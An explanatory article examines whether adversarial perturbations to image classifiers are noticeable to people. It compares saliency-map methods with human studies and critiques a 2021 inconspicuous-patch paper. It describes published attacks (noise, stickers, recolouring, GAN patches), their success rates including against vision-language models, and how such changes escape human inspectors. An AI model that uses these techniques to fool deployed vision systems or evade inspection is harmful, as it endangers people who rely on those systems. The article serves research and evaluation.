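# Saliency maps and human studies as tests of whether adversarial perturbations are noticeable

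## What it means for an adversarial change to go unnoticed

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns vision models, which do things like name the object in a photograph, read road signs or match a face to a database. Papers that present a new way to fool such a model often add that people will not notice the change, and they support this claim in one of two ways. Some compute a visual saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of an image draws human attention, and point out that the change lies where the estimate is low. Others show the images to people and record their answers. How much either kind of evidence shows depends on what "not notice" means, and the literature uses the phrase for at least four different things.

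### Perturbations, patches and unrestricted examples

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input so that a model gives a wrong output. The best-known form is a faint pattern spread over a whole image. In the usual example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after the pattern is added. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that this pattern is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. Most attacks of this form limit the size of the change. Given an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and no pixel changes by more than a set amount ε, which papers often give on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

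An adversarial patch confines the whole change to one region of the image, usually with no limit on how much each pixel there may change. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard image classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

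Unrestricted adversarial examples have no numerical limit on how much pixels can change. A simple way to make one is to recolour a photograph. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue of every pixel by the same amount and adjusted how strong the colours were, but left the brightness alone, which preserved shapes and shading. They tried up to 1,000 such shifts per picture, stopping if the classifier made a mistake. The classifier's accuracy on a set of small colour photographs fell from 93.6% to 5.7%.

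The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial images that the model under attack, called the victim model, gets wrong. It does not measure what a person sees, and papers calculate it differently. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, counted an attempt as a success only when the network gave the particular wrong answer they had picked beforehand. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, exclude every image that the model got wrong before it was altered, because an attacker could otherwise claim a success by changing nothing. The classifier in the recolouring experiment erred on 6.4% of unaltered photographs. The rate also varies with the victim. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report 60% against OpenAI's GPT-6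 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the same attack.

### The inspector

Whether an adversarial change is noticeable matters only if someone might notice it. Attack papers tend to assume such a person without describing them. It could be a guard beside the face-recognition camera, or a road worker who would take down a tampered sign. An inspector who spots the change can remove the input before it does harm. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) relies on this assumption when it objects that earlier physical attacks "are visually apparent to humans when inspecting the object".

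*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers when a person would actually inspect an attacker's input. In one scenario, people on a banned list try to get past face-recognition cameras while guards patrol the area. The guards will stop anyone in an obvious mask, but they don't know the banned faces, so any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face will work. In another, a pirate streaming a boxing match must evade a copyright filter. The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they tolerate obvious cropping. A thief who unlocks a stolen phone with a model of its owner's face may face no inspector. Brown and colleagues, who made the toaster patch, had already noted that many models run without a person checking every input.

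After going through such cases, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker needed a change that nobody could tell from the original. A subtler change may still buy the attacker deniability, or more time before somebody catches on. That was in 2018, and a convincing case may have turned up since, but their way of proceeding still suits any attack paper: say who the inspector is, whether they hold the original, how long they look and whether they expect tampering. (A program may screen the inputs too. Such software detection is a separate matter from what people see.)

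### Four claims under one word

With the inspector in view, the claims come apart. The table gives each a short name and a question that would test it.

| Claim | What it asserts | Question for observers |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Nobody can tell the altered image from the original when both are in view | "Which of these two images is the altered one?" |
| Unnoticed | An observer who sees the altered image alone does not detect an alteration | "Has this image been altered?", put for altered and unaltered images in random order |
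| Natural-looking | The observer may see the alteration but finds it ordinary | "What, if anything, stands out here, and would you expect to come across it?" |
| Recognisable | The observer still names the object correctly | "What is this a picture of?" |

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested indistinguishability by showing 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side and asking "Which image is perturbed?" Volunteers could also answer that both were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three noise strengths. This test is demanding for the attacker because volunteers can compare the altered picture directly with the original, and any difference they see gives it away. Researchers can also vary the strength to look for the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing.

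Zhao and colleagues tested the claim that an alteration goes unnoticed. Their participants saw 50 single images, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". With ε = 16, they caught 42% of the altered images and labelled 98% of the originals "clean". The 98% matters because someone who labelled every image "perturbed" would also catch every altered one. Since participants rarely mislabelled the originals, the 42% means that they did see something in many of the altered images. Yet the paper's introduction describes attacks of this type as imperceptible to humans.

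Judging whether a changed image looks natural does not require comparing it with the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents large changes of colour and texture and supports them with user studies in which people found the results more natural than those of other attacks. Researchers often express such a finding as a naturalness rating, and it can hold even if every observer sees that somebody has edited the picture.

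The weakest requirement on an attacker is that people can still recognise what the image shows. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image. Human judges decide only whether it is unambiguously a bird, unambiguously a bicycle, or neither. A bird in garish false colours would pass. This criterion suits the contest, which was meant to find models that never make confident mistakes on clear pictures, whether or not anyone would notice the manipulation.

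If people cannot tell an image from its original, even with both in view, the image should satisfy the other three claims about as well as the original does. Satisfying those three claims does not imply that people cannot tell the two images apart. Recognisability is not simply the weakest of the four claims, because an image can pass for an untouched photograph and still show the wrong thing. Hosseini and Poovendran make this criticism of an earlier method, whose generated images looked natural but might no longer belong to the original class.

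The same two authors nonetheless treat two of the claims as one. They write that the perturbation in their own recoloured pictures "is not visible", and explain this as meaning that the result is smooth and looks natural. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes unrestricted attacks as ones that "significantly modify the image" and yet can be imperceptible to humans. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on a network that assesses medical scans, requires a perturbation to be imperceptible but explains this through the human observer's classification and localisation of what is in the scan, which is recognisability plus location.

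Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example x′, made from an original x, by three separate conditions: most people give x′ the same label as x, the model gives x′ a different label, and people's ratings of how modified x′ looks stay close to their ratings of real images. They write the last condition as |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is the rating, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. They compare x′ with images from the same source rather than with an ideal photograph, which is sensible because older pictures in research collections can look odd even when unmodified. They tested six published attacks in a study with 346 people, and all six failed the rating condition.

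### Hard cases

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong sign they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They call the change "visible, but inconspicuous". The stickers imitate graffiti, and the paper includes a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign to show how ordinary it is. Every driver can see the stickers, so the sign is neither indistinguishable from a clean one nor unnoticed, but the researchers claim that nobody suspects the stickers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black or white stickers that don't imitate graffiti, in the same position on every sign.

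With the sticker, the answer people give in a study can also depend on whether they are asked about the image or the sign. A careful observer could say that "this image" has not been altered, because it is an unedited photograph of a sign with stickers on it, but would say that the sign has been. A road crew may also clean the sign simply because it is dirty, and so end the attack without suspecting one. Similarly, Brown and colleagues suggest that people might notice the toaster patch but take it for a form of art.

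Whether people can tell a picture with faint noise from the original depends on how the two are compared, so a study has to state its method. The pictures may look identical side by side, yet the altered pixels may flicker when the pictures alternate in the same place on a screen. The flicker is irrelevant to an inspector who sees only one copy, because there is no second picture to alternate with. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people can tell pictures apart also depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. They also mention that people would hardly notice a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, although most pixel-by-pixel measures count this as a large change.

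Whether people notice recolouring depends on the object. A red car recoloured blue looks like any other blue car, so an observer who sees it alone has no reason to suspect tampering, though the change is obvious next to the original. People will notice the same colour shift at once in a face or a sky, but they will still recognise what they see. Hosseini and Poovendran say that the object stays recognisable in all their sample images, and they concede that some look more like natural colour photographs than others. Fazlija and colleagues list Hosseini and Poovendran's paper among those with no evaluation of image quality, so its only evidence that the changes are "not visible" is the images themselves.

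### Two early studies that measured something else

Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attack raised selected pixels to full intensity, an average of 32 in each successful image, and succeeded 97.1% of the time. They asked 349 participants recruited online whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one.

A group of 74 people who saw only unaltered samples named 95.3% of the digits correctly. Another 184 people saw samples with varying amounts of change. As long as the attack had altered fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, they named 90% correctly, and beyond that point the figure fell to 71%. A further 203 people saw samples in which the authors varied how strongly each pixel changed, and named 95% correctly overall. (The groups add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

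The data do not support the authors' conclusion that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation". The threshold of 14.29% corresponds to 112 pixels, and a participant could see all of those specks and still read a 4 as a 4. Neither question gave participants a chance to mention the specks. The paper also says that a variant of the attack, which removes intensity instead of adding it, "seems harder to detect by the human eye", which implies that the main version is easier to see. The study does show that the altered digits remained largely recognisable, although accuracy on them was about five points lower than on the clean ones.

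Misnaming an object does not show that a person noticed the change, just as naming it correctly does not show that the change went unnoticed. Elsayed and colleagues demonstrated this with 38 people, who saw each image on a fast screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut visual processing short. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The noise, computed on ten networks at once, pushed each image towards the wrong option.

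People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. Any noise might have that effect, so the team added a control with the same noise flipped upside down. Accuracy was higher with the flipped noise, clearly for the pets and vegetables but only marginally for the spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed it towards "dog" and have to choose between dog and cat. Participants chose the class that the noise favoured more often than chance.

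So the noise influenced what people took the object to be, but their button presses didn't record whether they noticed it. The researchers had chosen a noise strength, ε = 32, that was "large enough to be noticeable by humans on the computer screen". This was twice the limit at which participants in a study by Zhao and colleagues caught 42% of altered images. The researchers also judged that a person with unlimited time would generally still name the object correctly. A person can therefore misname the object in a picture shown for 63 milliseconds and name it correctly after a long look, even though the noise is the same.

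## What the different kinds of saliency map measure

Researchers studying adversarial images use "saliency map" for four different things. All four look alike because each is a heat map laid over the photograph, bright where some quantity is high. But they show different quantities, and only a gaze map records what people did when shown that image.

| Map | Made from | A high value at a pixel means |
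|---|---|---|
| Contrast map | The image alone | The pixel differs from its surroundings |
| Fixation prediction | The image and a model trained on eye-tracking records | People are likely to look there |
| Gaze map | Eye-tracking records for this image | People did look there |
| Explanation map | The image and a classifier | That region influenced the classifier's output |

The contrast map and the fixation prediction are both visual saliency maps. An explanation map describes the classifier and gives no direct information about people. When an attack paper includes saliency maps, as Bai, Luo and Zhao's 2021 paper on an inconspicuous patch does, readers need to know which calculation produced them.

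### Contrast with the surroundings

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) combined several image features, measured at several scales, into one map. A simulated neural network then selected locations in order of decreasing saliency. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) lists the features as contrasts of colour, intensity and orientation. The calculation uses no eye-tracking data and is based on the idea that people look at things that differ from their surroundings.

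Fine-grained saliency is a simpler method of this type. Montabone and Soto (2010) developed it so that a mobile robot could detect people at 15 frames per second, and the results they report concern that task, not the prediction of gaze. OpenCV, a free library of vision software, includes the method, so anyone can produce such a map with a few lines of code. The calculation goes roughly like this:

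1. Convert the image to grey, so that each pixel has a single brightness.
2. Draw a square window around a pixel and average the brightness of the other pixels in it.
3. Subtract this average from the pixel's own brightness. If the pixel is brighter than its surroundings, enter the difference in an "on" map. If it is darker, enter the size of the difference in an "off" map.
4. Repeat with windows of other sizes, then combine the on maps with one another and the off maps with one another.
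5. Merge the two results into the final map.

To avoid the slow process of averaging every window from scratch, the method builds an integral image, a table in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that position. The sum over any rectangle then takes four look-ups: the entry at the bottom right, minus those at the top right and bottom left, plus the one at the top left. A window 61 pixels wide therefore takes no more computation than one 3 pixels wide. Montabone and Soto's maps show fine detail because they keep the original resolution at every scale, whereas other methods repeatedly shrink the picture to reach the larger scales.

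### A worked example

Suppose a large plain image of brightness 100 contains a square patch, 15 pixels wide, of brightness 200, and we average the three differences from windows 15, 31 and 61 pixels wide. These sizes make the arithmetic easy, and real software may use others. For the pixel at the centre of the patch, the 31-pixel window holds 960 other pixels, of which 224 belong to the patch. Their average is (224 × 200 + 736 × 100) / 960 = 123.3, so the difference is 76.7. The smallest window lies entirely inside the patch, so its difference is zero.

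In one variant of this image, the patch has a value of 105, close to its surroundings. In another, the patch is 200 again, but the plain surround becomes a texture of five-pixel tiles that alternate between 20 and 180, which also averages 100.

| Pixel | 15-pixel window | 31-pixel window | 61-pixel window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the patch, 200 on plain 100 | 0 | 77 | 94 | 57 |
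| Centre of the patch, 105 on plain 100 | 0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Centre of the patch, 200 on the texture | 0 | 79 | 94 | 58 |
| Centre of a texture tile, far from the patch | 71 | 80 | 80 | 77 |

Matching the patch to 105 cuts its score to a twentieth, in proportion to the drop in contrast from 100 to 5. The texture hardly changes the patch's own score, but the tiles around it now score higher, so the patch appears on the map as a dim spot in a bright field. Yet most people would quickly spot a blank square in a chequered pattern. The method gives the patch a low score because it compares each pixel with an average, which does not reflect the break in the pattern.

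Colour causes a larger error. The functions that Montabone (2008) declared in *saliency.h* for his own implementation compute an intensity channel and take neighbourhood means on an image named "gray", and none of them handles colour. This strongly suggests that the method uses only brightness, though the declarations alone don't prove it.

A contrast method that first converts the image to grey can give a vivid red patch a score of zero. The usual conversion is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A patch with red 255, green 40 and blue 0 converts to 99.7, which rounds to 100. On a grey surround of 100, the map is then blank, although anyone with normal colour vision would notice the patch. Contrast methods with colour channels avoid this. The method in *Traditional Saliency Reloaded* (Frintrop, Werner and Martín García, 2015) compares red with green and blue with yellow, as well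 as light with dark. Red exceeds green by 215 in the patch and by 0 in the surround, so this method would respond to the patch.

### Gaze maps

To make a gaze map, researchers show an image to a group of people and record where their eyes rest. Most eye trackers film the eye under infrared light and work out gaze direction from the pupil and reflections on the cornea (Kasneci, Maquiling and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to Eye Tracking*). Each participant first looks at a set of known points so that the software can match eye positions to places on the screen. Some error remains, so a fixation (a pause of the eye) recorded near the border of a patch may belong on the other side.

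Recorded fixations are isolated points, so researchers blur them into a continuous map. With M fixations at positions x₁ to x_M, the usual formula is

p(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ N(x; xⱼ, h²I),

where N is a round Gaussian hill centred on fixation xⱼ and h is its width. By convention h is one degree of visual angle, or about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away.

That blur matters a great deal for small patches. If a patch is one degree wide and someone looks at its exact centre, only about 15% of that fixation's weight falls inside the patch, and the rest is spread over the surroundings. Counting the fixations inside the patch and the people who ever looked there avoids the problem.

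Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, tested the one-degree convention by using the fixations of all observers but one to predict where the remaining observer looked. The convention performed so badly that they recommend abandoning it. Their own method gives each hill a separate width, hⱼ = α / √p̃(xⱼ), where p̃ is a first rough estimate of the map and α is a constant. The hills are narrow where fixations are dense, for example on a face, and wide where they are sparse.

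They also mix in a general preference for the centre of images, a small uniform component, and the output of a fixation predictor. This makes sense when only about 15 people have seen each image and the aim is to estimate where the next person will look. But because part of the map is then a prediction, it is less suitable as independent evidence about an unusual image.

A gaze map also depends on what the viewers were asked to do. Most of the large collections come from free viewing, in which participants just look at pictures. According to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025), experimenters commonly tell participants that they will have to recognise the pictures later, to keep them engaged. An inspector who suspects tampering has a different task and may look at different parts of a picture.

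### Fixation predictors

A fixation predictor learns from gaze records to estimate where people would look in a new image. The best-known series is DeepGaze. *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* describes the second version, which starts with a network already trained on another vision task. That network turns the image into features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. A much smaller "readout" network, trained on fixations, converts the features at each position into one score. The model then blurs the scores, adds a preference for the centre of the image and converts the result into fixation probabilities.

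Kümmerer and colleagues follow the same plan in a newer model, which Agrawal and colleagues call DeepGaze MSDB. Leaving out details, its last step is

p(x) = exp(β·s(x) + w·log c(x)) / Σ exp(β·s + w·log c),

where s is the blurred score, c is the centre preference, β and w are weights, and the sum runs over all pixels. The model examines the image at several resolutions, including some that depend on how large the picture appeared to the observers. Training adjusts the readout network so that recorded fixations receive high probability.

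Because the probabilities must add up to one, each patch's value is relative to the rest of the picture. If a patch's surroundings become more interesting, its probability falls even though the patch hasn't changed. The same patch also tends to get a lower value in a corner than in the middle. Even if nothing in a picture attracts attention, the model still distributes the full 100% across it.

The map also doesn't show the order of fixations. To get a sequence of fixations from DeepGaze, *Why We Look Where We Look* had to take the highest point, block out a circle 2.6 degrees wide around it, take the next highest, and so on for four fixations.

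A saliency map can be learned without eye-movement data. DeepMeaning, which *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) uses for comparison, was trained instead on people's ratings of how meaningful small pieces of a scene are.

### How well predictors match recorded gaze

On ordinary photographs, the best fixation predictors now come close to the limit set by differences between people. The usual test is MIT300, a set of 300 images whose gaze records the organisers keep private. One common score is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It is the probability that the map has a higher value at a randomly chosen place where somebody looked than at a randomly chosen place where nobody did. A map with random values would score 50% on average.

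Agrawal and colleagues report an AUC of 89.4% for DeepGaze MSDB on MIT300. They estimate that other people's fixations, combined as described above, would predict a new person's fixations with an AUC of 90.5%, which is the practical ceiling for a model. The ceiling is below 100% because people do not all look at the same places.

AUC compresses differences near the top, so they also report information gain:

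IG = (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [p(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ)],

where the xᵢ are recorded fixations and p₀ is a baseline that knows only people's preference for the centre. DeepGaze MSDB gains 1.26 bits per fixation against a ceiling of 1.45. In other words, it gives the places where people looked about 2.4 times the probability that the baseline gives them, and the ceiling corresponds to about 2.7 times. On two other benchmarks, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview, the model reaches 88% and 94% of the ceiling's information gain.

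Earlier estimates of the ceiling were so low that the model appeared to predict where people look better than other people's fixations did. The new ceiling is a mixture that includes DeepGaze MSDB, which may look circular. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the model contributes information about what people tend to look at in other images, and that they score the mixture only on held-out fixations.

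Contrast models predict gaze far less well. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction and Analysis of News* (2025) reproduces the MIT300 scores for the model of Itti and colleagues: an AUC of 54%, barely above chance, against 88% for DeepGaze IIE, an earlier member of the DeepGaze series. Its correlation with gaze maps is 0.13, against 0.82 for DeepGaze IIE. The contrast model's lack of a centre preference does not explain all of the gap, because it still scores 54% against 79% on a variant of the AUC that removes the benefit of favouring the centre. These figures do not cover fine-grained saliency, but there is no obvious reason to expect that method to do much better, since it apparently drops colour and orientation.

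The high scores of the newer models depend on test conditions that resemble the training conditions. Using five collections of gaze records, Kümmerer and colleagues trained their model on one collection and tested it on another, and it lost more than 40% of its information gain. Training on four other collections still left 58% of that loss. Much of the remaining loss came from differences in things like how strongly gaze favoured the centre and how large the pictures appeared. The researchers recovered 76% of this remaining loss by refitting fewer than 20 settings to the new collection, and about 50 images were nearly enough to do so. This correction is impossible for someone who runs a ready-made predictor on adversarial images without any gaze records, so the benchmark score is probably too optimistic for that use.

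A predictor with a good average score can also fail on individual images. Kümmerer and colleagues found that their model underestimates how much people look at simple patterns and abstract drawings. Agrawal and colleagues identified the six images on which the same model was furthest from recorded gaze, and two were paintings. In another, it missed road markings in the foreground of a river scene, and in another it favoured large lettering over an artist's name on a small ticket. Many adversarial patches are themselves abstract patterns, and benchmark averages are weak evidence of how well a predictor handles them.

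### Explanation maps

An explanation map starts from a classifier's output and traces it back to the image. The most common kind is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Many classifiers end with a layer that holds a stack of small grids, Aₖ, each of which records where in the image some learned feature occurs. For a class with score y, Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters to the score:

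αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j),

where Z is the number of cells in a grid. It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j)).

Suppose two grids have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they hold 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A cell where they hold 1 and 6 gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is negative, so it is set to 0. Software then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture. The grid is often seven cells wide, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels across in a 224-pixel-wide image. The smooth blobs in published figures get their shape from this enlargement.

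A Grad-CAM map for "toaster" on the photograph of the banana with the toaster sticker would presumably be bright on the sticker. That would indicate that the classifier relied on the sticker, but not whether a person at the table would look at it. A different classifier could also produce a different map from the same photograph.

Other explanation maps work pixel by pixel. The simplest takes the size of the gradient, |∂y/∂xᵢ|, which measures how much the class score would move if pixel i changed slightly. Attackers can use the same information to decide which pixels to change. Papernot and colleagues, whose attack put bright specks on handwritten digits, chose the pixels with what they call an adversarial saliency map. For a wrong answer t that the attacker wants, and pixels that the attack will brighten, the value at pixel i is

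Sᵢ = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if brightening the pixel raises the output for t and lowers the combined output for all other answers. Otherwise Sᵢ is zero. Take a pixel with a gradient of +0.3 for the wanted answer and −0.2 for the others together: it gets 0.06. If the gradient for the others is +0.1, the pixel gets zero, however much it helps the wanted answer.

An attacker's saliency map can have a high value in a black corner where no one would look. If the attack turns that pixel white, a contrast map of the altered image will also be bright there, since a white pixel on black has about as much contrast as possible. So a pixel that is "salient" to an attacker can be inconspicuous to people at first and become conspicuous because the attack changes it.

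### Turning a map into a number

Judging a heat map by eye is risky because programs often stretch each map so that its highest value becomes the brightest colour. In the worked example, the maps for the patches of 200 and 105 on the plain surround would then be identical, apart from rounding, although one patch has twenty times the contrast of the other. Agrawal and colleagues warn that under such scaling a nearly even distribution of gaze can look as "hot" as a sharply concentrated one.

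One way to get a number is to calculate the share of total saliency inside the altered region R:

share = Σ_{i in R} Sᵢ / Σ_{all i} Sᵢ.

The share is hard to interpret without the region's area. If a patch covers 4% of the picture and holds 8% of the saliency, its pixels are on average twice as salient as those in the picture as a whole. Even when adjusted for area, the share has the same weakness as the stretched heat map. The patches with brightness 200 and 105 get the same share, because the plain surround has no saliency except what the patch creates. Some of the saliency a patch creates also falls outside the region. A plain pixel just beyond the middle of the brighter patch's edge scores about 25, because the patch raises the average around it.

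Processing a saliency map can greatly change a region's share of the total saliency. *Fast Graph-Based Object Segmentation for RGB-D Images* (2016) scales its saliency map to run from 0 to 1, then raises every value to the fourth power to pick out the borders of objects. Suppose a patch covers a tenth of an image and has a saliency of 0.5, and the rest of the image has 0.1. Raising the values to the fourth power increases the patch's share of the total from 36% to 99%.

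To sort pixels into "salient" and "not salient", OpenCV's *Class cv::saliency::StaticSaliency* calculates a new threshold for each map, advising against a fixed one because saliency values vary from picture to picture. Whether a patch counts as salient therefore still depends on what else the picture contains.

Another approach is to compare the altered image's map with the original's. A researcher can average the absolute change per pixel, but this understates changes confined to small patches. If the map rises by 100 on a scale of 255 within 1% of the image and stays the same elsewhere, the average change is only 1. Other measures include the correlation between the two maps and their similarity. A saliency package documented on pkg.go.dev calculates similarity by scaling each map to sum to one, taking the smaller of the two values at every pixel, and adding these up, so identical maps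 score 1. This measure can also miss small patches. If a patch makes one cell in an even map of 100 cells five times as salient as the rest, the similarity is still 0.96, even though that cell is now by far the most salient. The correlation has a different weakness, because it does not change if every value in one of the maps doubles.

Comparing saliency maps can also miss a change that replaces one salient object with another. If a garish patch covers a face, the region may be just as salient as before, so the map barely changes. Researchers can check for this by putting a harmless patch, such as an ordinary sticker, of the same size in the same place and calculating the same scores. If the sticker scores as low as the adversarial patch, the low score reflects the location or the method more than the attacker's skill at hiding the change.

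## The 2021 study that paired saliency maps with a user survey

Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) used both saliency maps and a user survey to argue that observers are unlikely to notice a small patch generated by a program to match the surrounding photograph. Their paper is an early example of this pairing. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) had already published the same survey results in a preprint, *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*.

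### The patch and its rivals

The patch is a square 40 pixels wide in an image 299 pixels wide, so it covers 1.8% of the area. The researchers place it where Grad-CAM, an explanation map, indicates that the victim model is most sensitive. This helps the attack but may make the patch harder to hide, since the sensitive region often lies on the main object, where people also tend to look.

To paint the patch, they train a generative adversarial network, which pairs two programs. A generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator sees the patch together with its surroundings, so the generator can only fool it by matching them. Training begins with a coarse version of the patch, adds finer detail in stages, and minimises

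L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_rec + γ·L_tv.

L_adv falls as the victim model makes more mistakes, and L_GAN falls as the discriminator makes more mistakes. L_rec keeps the patch close to the pixels it replaces, L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α, β and γ set the balance between the terms. Only L_adv makes the patch adversarial. The other terms push it towards a smooth texture that blends in, though individual pixels can still change by about 200 on the 0-to-255 scale. The generator trains on a single photograph and makes patches only for that photograph.

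The 2021 paper compares this patch with three older ones, two of which were not designed to be hidden. Brown and colleagues wanted their toaster sticker, which later papers call Google Patch, to work in any scene, and chose not to keep its changes imperceptible. They also disguised some patches with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign to make them less salient to people, but measured only how well these patches fooled classifiers. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) also allows visible noise, but confines it to about 2% of the image and keeps it off the main object.

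Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, did aim for a natural appearance. Their method, PS-GAN, adds adversarial noise to a picture the attacker chooses, such as a scrawl to go on a traffic sign. They call this noise "inapparent to human beings" and support the description with example images, not a study of people. The description covers only the noise, while the scrawl itself is meant to pass as ordinary, like the graffiti-style stickers on the stop sign.

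### How often the patches fooled a classifier

Bai, Luo and Zhao took ten photographs from each of ten categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, they trained one generator against Inception V3, a classifier from 2015, and used it to make 1,000 patches. They also tried the same 100,000 patches on other classifiers. The table gives attack success rates for Inception V3 and two of the others.

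| Patch | Inception V3 | MNASNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconspicuous patch (2021) | 99.58% | 83.68% | 99.25% |
| PS-GAN | 88.01% | 83.54% | 99.50% |
| Google Patch | 56.94% | 72.59% | 97.20% |
| LaVAN | 48.33% | 83.30% | 99.00% |

The new patch has a clear lead only on Inception V3, the model it was trained against. Some of that lead is probably because each new patch has to work on only one photograph in one place, whereas a Google Patch has to work on any image in any position. Karmon and colleagues note that a Google Patch must cover about 10% of an image to succeed in about 90% of cases, so a version the size of the new patch would be at a disadvantage.

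LaVAN also did better when its developers, Karmon and colleagues, tested it. They placed patches covering about 2% of the image area in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, and Inception V3 misclassified 78.9% of them. When they tailored the noise to one image and one position, the figure rose to 98%, although this noise used values that ordinary image files can't store. The 48.33% is therefore a poor measure of what LaVAN can do.

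The GoogLeNet results are odd because an attack normally works best on the model it was made for, yet Google Patch and LaVAN do far better on GoogLeNet than on Inception V3. For the new patch, the rate only ranges from 99.19% to 99.36%, even between categories as different as zebras and desktop computers. GoogLeNet may have misclassified many of these photographs without any patch, but Luo and colleagues do not give its error rate on the unaltered images, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

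The same doubt affects the result for another classifier, a version of MobileNetV2 hardened against attacks. The new patch succeeded against it 79.52% of the time. Luo and colleagues cite an accuracy of 50.40% for this model but do not make clear whether the figure is for ordinary images. If it is, the model misclassifies about half of them even without a patch.

### Saliency maps without a score

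The researchers made the saliency maps with Montabone and Soto's method, which measures contrast with the surroundings. They show a few photographs, both unaltered and with each patch in turn, and place each version beside its map. The older patches appear on the maps as distinct squares, while the new patch hardly appears. Every patch is in the same place on a given photograph, so location cannot explain the difference.

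However, they did not quantify the maps for all 100 photographs, for example by calculating the patch's share of the total saliency or how much each map differed from that of the original photograph. They showed only a handful of examples, so a reader cannot tell how often the new patch also produced a visible square.

Bai, Luo and Zhao write that with these maps "we can easily approximate what people are focusing on", but they recorded no eye movements to check this. They also trained the patch to match its surroundings, so a faint contrast map mainly shows that the training worked.

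### The survey

The survey is the stronger evidence. The researchers prepared 100 images, of which 50 had the new patch and the other 50 had a PS-GAN patch, a Google Patch or no patch. They do not report how many of the second 50 were of each kind. They split the 100 images into five sets of 20, and each participant chose one set and marked every image in which they noticed a synthetic patch. The researchers collected 102 anonymous answer sheets online, or about 2,040 judgements. According to the preprint, all participants had at least an undergraduate education.

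Participants marked 36.96% of the images with the new patch, 89.90% of those with a PS-GAN patch and 93.63% of those with a Google Patch. They also marked 12.15% of the natural images, which had no patch.

Participants saw each image without its original, so this procedure is suitable for testing the claim that a change goes unnoticed. The 12.15% figure suggests that some marks on patched images were also guesses or mistakes.

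### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory separates how well people can see a patch from how readily they report one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory applies wherever people must tell two types of stimulus apart. The hit rate H is the share of altered images that observers mark as altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unaltered images that they mark as altered.

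The theory assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a patch. A natural photograph may contain an odd shadow that looks like a patch, and a real patch may match its background, so the amounts for images with and without a patch form overlapping bell curves. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the criterion as flexible, because observers can adjust it to the consequences of each kind of mistake. A guard who gets into trouble for every missed patch will set it low and raise many false alarms.

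Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

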